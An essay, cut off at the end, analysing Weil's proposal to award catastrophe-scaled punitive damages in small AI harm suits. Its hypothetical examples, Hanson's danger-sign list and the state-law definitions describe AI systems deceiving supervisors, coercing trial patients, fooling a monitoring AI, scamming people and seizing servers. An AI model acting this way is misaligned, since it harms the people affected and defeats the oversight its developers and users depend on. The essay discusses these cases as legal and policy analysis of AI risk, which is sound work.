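# Which ordinary AI harm cases could carry catastrophe-scaled punitive damages

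## The proposal and the lawsuits it depends on

Tort law lets people sue whoever injured them. It covers nearly every civil wrong except breach of contract, including car crashes, punches, botched surgery, and dangerous products. In the last few years, American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to remain the main legal control on AI development until governments regulate it more firmly.

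Some legal scholars want courts to use such suits against a larger danger as well. If an AI system injures a few people in a way that reveals its maker had also risked a catastrophe, they think the court should make the maker pay for the injuries plus a sum scaled to the catastrophe that did not happen. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed the idea furthest. The proposal can change what AI companies do only if suitable injuries occur, the victims sue, and the suits end in payment.

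### What a defendant may have to pay

A plaintiff who wins a tort suit receives compensatory damages. In theory, these should leave the victim indifferent between suffering the injury with the money and never suffering it, as Weil explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 podcast interview. In some cases the court adds punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. US law generally reserves them for malice or recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a known and serious risk. A jury decides what happened and how much the defendant owes, while a judge decides whether the law allows punitive damages in the case.

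A judgment is the court's final decision on who owes what. Often the parties reach a settlement first, in which the defendant agrees to pay and the plaintiff drops the claim, so no jury sets an amount for punitive damages.

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger are strictly liable for the injuries that follow, however careful they were. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argued that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. That reform concerns whether victims recover anything, while his punitive damages proposal concerns how much they recover.

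Damages also encourage care. A driver who expects to pay for a pedestrian's injuries has a reason to slow down, and an AI company that expects to pay for the harm its model does to third parties has a reason to test the model longer before release. Weil worries that the amount a company expects to pay stops rising once the harm exceeds the company's assets.

### Harms too large for anyone to pay

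Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution. The table shows what each choice is worth to the public and to the developer, calculated from his figures and assuming the developer is liable for any harm regardless of fault. The last two columns show the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by what each side would lose.

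| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Moving from basic to comprehensive precautions costs an extra $190 million and reduces expected harm by $1.8 billion. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $45 million, so the developer stops at basic precautions.

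Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for this reason. A firm that can avoid paying anything by proving it took care has a motive to buy the expensive safeguards. He still concludes that tort law cannot give adequate incentives against harms this large, because litigation is costly and courts make mistakes.

Bankruptcy is the mildest version of the problem. Weil also has in mind catastrophes that would leave no working courts, and human extinction, after which nobody could sue. He calls a harm "practically compensable" if a court could actually collect damages for it, and uninsurable risk is the risk of any harm beyond that. The threshold between the two is unsettled. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. In his article, he set the threshold at $1 trillion.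 In practice, he would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it can buy more coverage.

### The clinical trial

Weil proposes using punitive damages to make defendants pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens, in suits over harms small enough for them to compensate. His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it doesn't tell its human supervisors. It gets people to join through some mix of deception and coercion, hides what it is doing, and fools a second, more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue.

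*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives an example in which 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the AI system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000. Weil's full formula adjusts for elasticity, which measures how much precautions against the injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

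The patients' illness was far from a catastrophe, but Weil considers the case a near miss because of how the system behaved. It did something that neither its maker nor its user wanted and concealed it from everyone watching. It happened to reveal this fault over a single drug trial, but a system with more ambitious goals or a better grasp of its own situation might have behaved well until it had the chance to do far more damage. This one may have had narrow goals or a short time horizon, but the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident of that beforehand. They presumably thought it was safe, but by deploying it they took the larger risk and were lucky that the outcome was mild.

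Much of this is assumed, including the 0.2%, which Weil made up for the example. A real jury would have to get such a figure from opposing experts in a field where informed people disagree deeply about the odds. Weil grants that this is a formidable problem, but replies that a regulator would face it too, and sooner, before any failure of the system had provided evidence. That is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the number any easier to find. He also concedes that deployers might have a defence if they could show strong grounds for believing that the system's goals were narrow, since they might then not have risked anything so terrible, though he doubts that many could show it.

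The scheme also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, because a punitive award is limited by what the defendant can pay. According to Weil's 2024 essay, punitive damages could address harms a thousand times the insurable maximum if there were a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times the maximum if there were ten. With a maximum of $10 billion, they could address a $10 trillion catastrophe in the first case and a $100 billion one in the second.

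### From draft to statute book

In the 1990s, the law-and-economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying. If one victim in four sues, the defendant should pay that victim four times the harm suffered. Weil extends this reasoning to catastrophes that nobody could sue over. The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar for AI in a blog post on "foom liability" ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively). Under his proposal, punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with the number of listed danger signs present in a case.

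In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a draft dated 13 January, Weil (2024) proposed punitive damages that would "pull forward" the liability for catastrophes into suits over harm that defendants can pay for. He acknowledged in the abstract that such damages would have to be available without malice or recklessness. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the article in 2027 under the title "Closing the AI Accountability Gap". Weil and several co-authors took the idea to the insurance industry in *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, where he is a fellow. The report recommended expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil on the plan for 27 February 2026.

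"You should not expect the courts are going to follow my advice here," Weil told AXRP. State courts would have to abandon the recklessness requirement. The US Supreme Court would then have to accept that such awards respect due process, the constitutional guarantee that, among other things, gives defendants fair notice of the penalties they may face. Judges had not followed Polinsky and Shavell either, and Weil pointed out that they are far more prestigious than he is. He would still like plaintiffs to try, since even one state's agreement would be very valuable.

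Weil's proposal has a better chance in legislatures than in courts. A state statute overrides judge-made tort law and might also provide the notice that due process requires. It could also take effect before the first suitable injury, whereas courts can announce a rule only when a case reaches them. That timing matters because, in Weil's view, the expectation of liability changes a company's decisions.

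As of December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted the proposal. Laws on the most capable, or "frontier", models in California, New York and Illinois instead focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law passed in 2025 only after its sponsors traded away liability provisions, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

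Other bills would make suing harder or easier without addressing near misses. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would limit suits over the death or serious injury of 100 or more people if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In Congress, a House Democrat has floated a draft to help injured people sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, including attacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

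Even advocates of tough liability have mostly proposed rules for catastrophes themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for events such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage within a year. Weil's hundred sick patients would not meet any of those thresholds. An article in Lawfare, a legal commentary site, proposed that frontier companies share any catastrophic damages that exceed what one firm can pay. Pooling would raise the limit on what victims can collect but not remove it, and companies would still pay only after a disaster.

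Ramakrishnan's suggestions to legislatures come closer to Weil's. One would add damages beyond compensation when a developer injures someone and had failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. Another would add them when the developer had not hired independent investigators to look for such harms. A court could apply either rule by looking at what the developer did, without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and he wants regulators to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

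### What a qualifying case needs

Without a new statute, Weil's proposal depends on individual lawsuits. A qualifying case, one that could justify catastrophe-scaled punitive damages, has to meet four conditions:

- **A payable injury.** Someone must suffer harm that the law recognises, from a system whose maker or user they can identify, and the harm must be small enough for the defendant or its insurer to cover.
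- **A close tie to uninsurable risk.** The failure that caused the injury must be of a kind that could also have caused a catastrophe, so that a company working to prevent the one would also make the other less likely.
- **Legal grounds for punitive damages.** Under present law this usually means proof of malice or recklessness.
- **Payment at the end.** The plaintiff must win a judgment that survives appeal and collect it, or extract a settlement large enough to reflect what a jury might have awarded.

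Weil argues that the payments need not happen, as long as companies expect them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, thought ten cases would work much better than one, because victims do not always sue and juries vary. Weil agreed that a few cases would help.

Weil's own example would probably fail under today's law. The defendants could pay for the injuries, and he wrote the example so that those injuries are closely tied to the catastrophic risk. But it is hard to call deployers reckless if they honestly believed their system was safe, and Weil accepts that recklessness will be unprovable in most cases of AI harm. The case could also settle before a jury considered the $2 billion, for example if the defendants offered the hundred patients $15 million in total, which is 50% more than their losses.

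## Measuring how closely an injury is tied to catastrophic risk

A court awarding catastrophe-scaled punitive damages would need to distinguish Weil's clinical trial example from a case such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. Both companies may have taken the same catastrophic risk. But stopping the first system from deceiving its supervisors would also make a catastrophe less likely, whereas correcting the chatbot's dosage advice might barely change the odds. Weil proposes a formula to account for this difference, which he explained to AI safety researchers in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil 2024).

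### Weil's formula

The formula gives the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **S** is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- **N** is the uninsurable harm to expect from the defendant's conduct, which was $2 billion in the clinical trial.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total payable harm to expect from the same conduct, across all victims.
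- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- **EA** is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share of the payable harm. EP/EA raises that share if the plaintiff's injury is more closely tied to catastrophe than the average injury, and lowers it if the tie is looser.

To find an elasticity, Weil imagines precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm. If they also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2. In the clinical trial, every patient suffered the same kind of injury, so EP equalled EA, elasticity did not affect the amount, and each patient received a hundredth of N.

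Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system has actually done, since the company will presumably withdraw it once it misbehaves. The two figures should be close for a system that injures people regularly, but they can differ widely when injuries are rare. Suppose N is $2 billion and there is a one in ten chance of a single injury costing $10 million. The expected payable harm is $1 million, so if the injury happens, the formula gives an award of $2 billion × 10, or $20 billion. Because the company has a one in ten chance of owing that amount, its expected payment is $2 billion, as Weil intends. A jury that used the actual harm would set CT at $10 million and award $2 billion, which would reduce the expected payment to $200 million. Using expected harm is right in theory, but here it produces an award twice as large as the biggest insurance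 policies.

### Three injuries from one model

Elasticity starts to matter when one model injures people in different ways. Suppose N is again $2 billion and the model causes $100 million of payable harm. An agent (an AI system that acts on its own) breaks into a company's computers, people misuse the model to harm others, and the model's chatbot injures some of its users. The elasticities in the table are invented.

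| Injury | Compensatory damages | Elasticity | Share of harm × elasticity | Punitive damages | Punitive damages per $1 of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent intrusion | $10 million | 1 | 0.10 | $645 million | $64.50 |
| Misuse | $30 million | 0.5 | 0.15 | $968 million | $32.30 |
| Chatbot injuries | $60 million | 0.1 | 0.06 | $387 million | $6.50 |
| Total | $100 million | | 0.31 | $2 billion | $20 |

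The average elasticity, weighted by damages, is 0.31. The misuse victims collect the most because they suffered three times as much harm as the intrusion victims. Per dollar of harm, though, an intrusion victim receives ten times as much as a chatbot victim.

The awards add up to N only if EA is the weighted average elasticity, because the formula's total over all plaintiffs is N multiplied by that weighted average and divided by EA. The plain average of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 is about 0.53. Using it would make the awards $375 million, $563 million and $225 million, and the company would pay only 58% of the harm it risked. If the intrusion had caused the $60 million and the chatbot the $10 million, using the plain average would raise the total to $2.85 billion. Weil describes EA only as an average, so a judge would have to tell the jury which kind to use.

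### When only weakly tied injuries reach court

Now suppose that only the chatbot victims sue, and that the jury counts only their harm. CT shrinks to $60 million. The average elasticity becomes their own, 0.1, so EP/EA equals 1. They now collect the entire $2 billion, about $33 for every dollar of compensation instead of $6.50. They would collect the same amount if their elasticity were 0.001, because elasticity affects the award only relative to the average, and with no other injuries counted, the average is always their own.

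The jury could instead count the intrusion and misuse harms that nobody sued over. The chatbot victims would still receive $387 million, but nobody would collect the other $1.6 billion. Settlements would also cause this kind of shortfall. If only the chatbot injuries had happened, the jury would have no other harms to count.

In the comments below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil 2024), an online summary of Weil's article, he gave a condition that might help. Punitive damages would be available only "to the extent" that the most cost-effective further precautions against the injury would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. If applied as a yes-or-no test, this would exclude only injuries with an elasticity of about zero. The chatbot injuries would pass, since preventing them reduces the risk a little, and they would still carry all of N.

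The words "to the extent" suggest a sliding scale, which a court could create by multiplying by EP alone instead of EP/EA. Chatbot victims suing alone would then receive $200 million, a tenth of N, but if all three groups sued, their awards would total only $620 million. I think a minimum elasticity would be a better fix. If the minimum were 0.5, the intrusion and misuse victims would share the whole $2 billion, and chatbot victims suing alone would receive no catastrophe-scaled damages. Weil does not set a minimum, and under any minimum, a small difference in an expert's estimate could decide whether victims receive these damages, such as 0.45 instead of 0.55 when the minimum is 0.5.

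The condition also makes elasticity depend on which precaution is cheapest, which is a problem even in the clinical trial case. A nurse could have phoned each recruit to confirm that they had agreed freely. That might have prevented every injury at little cost, but the company would still have a system that deceives its supervisors, so the elasticity would be near zero. I think Weil's best reply is that the company did not know beforehand that the system would misbehave in recruitment. A company that can't foresee where its system will go wrong has to take general precautions, such as better monitoring or a longer test period, and those do reduce the larger risk. On that view, an injury nobody could have predicted in detail is more closely tied to catastrophic risk than one with an obvious, specific fix.

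### Estimating the risk after the injury

N can be very large even when the probability of catastrophe is very small. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, which makes N $80 billion, or eight times the size of the largest insurance policies.

He suggests that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, could estimate N by examining one route to catastrophe at a time. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and the chance that it would if it could. A route with a 10% chance of the first, a 1% chance of the second and $1 trillion of harm would add $1 billion to N. The sum across routes is a lower bound, since the testers will not think of every route.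 The testers could also look for general warning signs, such as resistance to shutdown and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

These tests would not produce elasticities. Testers could perhaps repeat them with the missing precaution in place and measure how far N fell, but the difference between two very uncertain numbers is even more uncertain.

Weil wants N to be the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the system, given what the company knew or should have known. "Should have known" matters because, as Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating new risks. A company should not get a lower N by choosing not to investigate them.

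Weil has given two different answers on whether the injury itself may raise N. In his law review draft, he wrote that testers may use the injury to decide which routes to examine, but should not raise the probability of any route because of it, since nobody knew about the injury when the company made its decision. A few months later, he told AXRP that "we can update on the fact that it failed in this particular way", though not by too much.

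The two statements are consistent if the injury counts only as evidence of what the company could have found out. If the clinical trial system had also lied in simple tests that any careful developer would have run, the patients' experience would help to show that the company should have expected deception, and N should be higher. If no affordable test would have caught the problem, the injury shows only that the company was unlucky, and N should not change. I doubt that many jurors could separate these two cases after hearing from a hundred sick patients. The injury can also affect N under the stricter rule. If testers add a route to their list because of what happened, their estimate of N goes up, since N is the sum of the routes they examine.

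### Hanson's danger signs

Robin Hanson's proposal avoids both N and elasticity. In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggested that the company should owe

D = (M + H) × F^k

where D is the total damages and H is the harm the victims suffered. M and F are numbers that policymakers would choose once for all cases, with M above zero and F above 1. The exponent k, which Hanson calls N, is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

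- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

The list follows the "foom" story, in which the self-improving system hides its changed values from its owners and eventually kills everyone. Hanson thinks so much has to go right for such a system that there should be many near misses for every disaster. It might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the ability to do much damage. If companies owe more the closer the miss, he argues, they will also work to prevent the disaster. He worries about foom less than many people do, and wanted a policy that would cost little if he is right and help a great deal if he is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky,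 probably the best-known believer in foom, responded, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

The formula can be applied to the clinical trial with M at $1 million, F at 3 and the patients' harm at $10 million. The system acted as an agent and deceived people, so at least two conditions hold and the company owes $11 million × 9, or $99 million. If the jury also finds a wide scope of tasks and negligent monitoring, the company owes $891 million. Both of those findings are arguable, and together they multiply the amount owed by nine. If all eight conditions held, the company would owe $72 billion.

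Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil sees the appeal but finds this formula arbitrary. It weights every condition equally, and many conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide whether a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving" counts.

Even so, Hanson's formula avoids the weakness I described above. The jury counts the conditions in the case before it, so a chatbot injury that meets one or two of them stays at a modest multiple regardless of who else sues. But the formula handles misuse poorly. If a person uses an AI model to make a pathogen and sickens a few neighbours, the model may only have followed instructions. Perhaps two of the eight conditions would hold (a wide scope of tasks and negligent monitoring), even though the event came close to one of the catastrophes people worry about most.

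Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested, as a compromise, a simple checklist that would approximate Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into a statute and require juries to follow it, but he did not think anyone yet had the technical knowledge to design a good one.

### Catastrophic risk in state law

Two state legislatures have already defined catastrophic risk, though for the purpose of deciding what developers must publish and report. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

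- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and risks from the lawful activities of the federal government. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

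To test how closely an injury is tied to catastrophic risk, a court could use the list of conduct but ignore the size of the harm, asking whether the model did one of the three things on a small scale. An agent that broke into a company's computers with nobody supervising it would meet the test. The clinical trial system, which slipped out of its users' control, probably would too. A chatbot that gave bad advice almost certainly would not. The test would divide misuse cases in a way that has little to do with danger, because help with a nerve agent would count but help with a cyberattack would not if a human directed every step.

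California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and one type comes close to Weil's idea of a near miss. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt, but the model has to deceive its developer. If the drug company in the clinical trial had deployed somebody else's model, deceiving the drug company would not be enough.

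The legislatures chose this conduct in advance, so a jury applying the test would not need to calculate anything. The test would only show whether an injury is on the list, so it would not give the jury an amount of damages. The $1 billion threshold is far below what insurers will cover, so a "catastrophic risk" under these statutes can be insurable. New York's act does not give private plaintiffs a right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing remedies in place.

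The statutes may be more useful to Weil as a source of evidence about N. Both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model and to publish summaries of the results, with some redactions allowed. Those documents would show part of what the company knew when it decided to release the model, and Weil wants juries to measure the risk as of that decision. Incident reports will be harder to use because both states exempt them from public-records requests.

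### Removing the small harms and leaving the large risk

A company might respond to catastrophe-scaled punitive damages by eliminating the injuries that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. This would be worse than doing nothing, because small failures also warn everyone else. Weil acknowledged to AXRP that companies might "iron out" the cases they would have to pay for without solving the larger problem.

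His formula partly prevents this. In the model with three kinds of injury, if the company eliminated the chatbot injuries, an elasticity of 0.1 means that N should fall by about 10%, to $1.8 billion. The intrusion and misuse victims would then receive all of the $1.8 billion, so the company would save $200 million in punitive damages, equal to the value of the catastrophic risk it removed. Cheap fixes that didn't reduce N would save only the compensation for the injuries they prevented.

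That protection disappears when no payable injuries are left, as Weil acknowledges. If the chatbot injuries were the only payable injuries, eliminating them would still reduce N by $200 million, but it would save the company the full $2 billion. The company would then have a strong incentive to spend heavily on making its chatbot gentle and very little on anything else.

In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that the formula should "put heavy weight on the elasticity" between the injury and the uninsurable risk. EP/EA gives elasticity heavy weight only when the calculation includes both closely and loosely tied injuries. Requiring a minimum elasticity for catastrophe-scaled damages would work better. It would remove the reward for eliminating chatbot injuries, since those would never carry such damages, although a company could still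 try to eliminate the few injuries that did.

Weil would also require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models become more capable. He argues that a cautious insurer would restrain companies that underrate the risk or expect few near misses. This works if the company is wrong, but if near misses really will be rare, the insurer will also expect few claims and charge low premiums.

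### Whether closely tied injuries will turn up

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts may have trouble finding many harms correlated with uninsurable risks, and that their estimates of the correlation will be improvised and will vary widely from case to case. Companies would therefore get a weak and confusing signal about what to fix, and might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

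Trout proposes that the federal government charge developers directly for the risk, through a fee on each training run for a model above a certain size. The government would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers themselves, about the odds of various disasters. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The fees could help fund safety research.

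Weil replied that regulators would have to estimate N too, and in a commentary for LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) he extended this point to every programme for reducing AI risk. That is true of Trout's programme, which would get its estimate from the survey. But Trout's programme doesn't need a tie between the risk and any injury, because his fee would be due even if the model never hurt anyone. Weil's reply therefore doesn't answer the objection about correlates.

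Weil told AXRP that he needs only a high probability that a dangerous system will have a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, not thousands of them. Filan worried about very capable systems that would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still try to take over and fail. It could scam people online to build up resources and seize the server it runs on before anybody shut it down, and its victims could sue. Even if a particular system would never have a near miss, he thought a very similar one probably would, so a developer that could not tell which kind it was building would still have reason to be careful. He conceded that if some kinds of catastrophe have no near misses, other policies will have to deal with them.

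Trout recommends a fee based on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Weil objects to taxes of this kind because two developers can train models of the same size with very different care, and a regulator may be unable to tell them apart beforehand. Weil's damages are strongest on this problem, because an injury can reveal which developer was careless. The choice between the two schemes therefore depends largely on how often careless developers cause revealing injuries before they cause catastrophes. That depends on whether small and large failures share causes.

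## Whether small failures and disasters share causes

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether small failures and disasters share causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial accidents, reported from about 50,000 workplace incidents that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 hurt nobody. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since, with major injuries at the top. Many concluded that a company could prevent deaths by dealing with the small mishaps at the bottom.

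Weil's proposal also depends on small failures outnumbering catastrophes and sharing causes with them (the link that elasticity measures). Heinrich's followers assumed both conditions, and researchers have since tested them separately.

### Injuries and deaths in American mines

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are no longer available. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, describe conflicting findings. One study of British railways found that near misses and accidents had similar causes, while another study found that fatal and lesser accidents had different causes. A study of medication errors found no fixed ratio.

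Yorio and Moore, who work for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then ran a much larger test. They used the records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to check whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. At least one miner died in 668 of the mine-years they studied. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

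| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent support for Weil in the middle column comes from mine size, since a mine with more workers has more minor injuries and more deaths. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, the two ordinary kinds of injury no longer predicted deaths. Disabling injuries still did, and so did events in which nobody was hurt.

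That last result makes sense because about three-quarters of the events were unplanned falls of the roof or rock face, which kill when somebody happens to be underneath. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events share more causes with deaths than ordinary injuries do. Their averages fit the idea. Mines that were about to have a death had reported about twice as many lost-time injuries per hour worked as other mines, but nearly seven times as many events without injury.

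The same problem of size would come up in court. A developer with a billion users will have more injured users than a small developer, and it probably also has more dangerous models. If a plaintiff showed that the companies with the most chatbot injuries also ran the largest catastrophic risks, company size alone might explain the correlation.

The mining study has two limits that matter for Weil. Yorio and Moore expect a mine that reduces its small incidents to have fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion, but they did not examine what caused either. A well-run mine might have fewer of both without one leading to the other. They also counted a year with one death the same as a year with a disaster that killed many, so their results cover the step from injury to death but not the much larger step to catastrophe.

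Still, the study gives a court some idea of where to look. Injury counts and minor injuries in general are poor guides. A better guide seems to be whether the event could easily have killed somebody, which depends on what happened physically. But many of the most informative events had no victim and so can't support a tort suit.

### Accidents involving the same hazard

In *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes* (2015), Linda Bellamy compared small and large accidents within a single type of hazard, rather than pooling every accident at a workplace. She concluded that small accidents can help to explain large ones if both involve the same hazard. A worker's fall from a ladder can help to explain fatal falls, and a small leak can help to explain a large one, but the fall is of little use for understanding the leak.

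Injury records do not always make the type of hazard obvious. For *Occupational Safety & Process Safety* (2020), Clay, Garcia and colleagues searched the files of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, for lessons about major chemical accidents. In one case, a worker at a chemical plant apparently fell from a roof, breaking a rib and injuring his head. The accident could have happened in any industry, and the researchers found no direct lesson in it for preventing explosions or toxic releases.

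In another case, two workers breathed chlorine and took time off with breathing problems. Their employer reported the injuries, and both workers expected to recover. The gas had escaped because water pumps and seals failed, which let it flow backwards through the water pipes to a tank that was open to the air. None of the operator's several hazard analyses of the plant had identified that route. Under slightly different conditions, the same fault might have released far more gas. The operator argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt, but the regulator disagreed.

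On paper, the man who fell was about as badly hurt as the two who breathed chlorine, so ranking the cases by compensation would not show a court which one revealed a danger to the neighbours. The court would have to ask how each injury happened and whether the same fault could have caused more harm.

Clay and colleagues also warn that injuries are a skewed sample of the underlying faults. People get hurt where they work, so injury records will feature equipment that needs constant attention and miss a corroded pipe in a remote corner. The records may also show a worker stepping in to stop a leak, when nobody will be there to stop the next one. Lawsuits over AI could have the same bias. Chatbots talk to people all day and will produce plaintiffs, while an agent that works overnight on a company's servers may fail many times before anyone outside the company suffers a loss.

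### The refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

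The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, found that a very low injury rate had misled BP about the danger. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), managers told a visiting executive in July 2004 that the refinery had its "best ever" injury rate. Between 2002 and 2004, however, releases of material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

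BP also appointed an outside panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal hazards, such as slips and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, from process hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which can kill many. BP had worked hard on personal hazards and improved a great deal, and it took this improvement as a sign that it was also controlling process hazards. The panel did not investigate the causes of the explosion, but it agreed with the CSB's investigators on this point.

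Like BP, other companies typically relied on personal injury figures at the time, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, and in 2010 the industry adopted a separate standard for measuring process safety. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes the same pattern more widely, with industries whose minor injury records have stopped improving still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

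Texas City fits the simple triangle badly but Bellamy's version fairly well. Many relevant warnings came before the disaster. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated. Any of those releases might have ignited, but nobody has a reason to sue over a vapour cloud that drifts away harmlessly.

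Managers at the refinery tracked how many process-safety tasks staff completed on time, and until 2003 that figure helped determine bonuses. After BP removed it from the formula, on-time completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. BP kept measuring and rewarding personal safety, and achieved it. If Weil's plan produced large punitive awards for AI injuries with weak ties to catastrophe, it could similarly push developers to prevent those injuries while neglecting catastrophic risks.

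Small accidents and disasters may still share causes. The CSB's investigators blamed budget cuts and weak leadership, and Clay and colleagues note that badly run organisations tend to run many things badly. But a company can improve its injury rate without fixing its management. BP had a good record on slips and falls while its plant was poorly maintained.

### Teaching a model one bad habit

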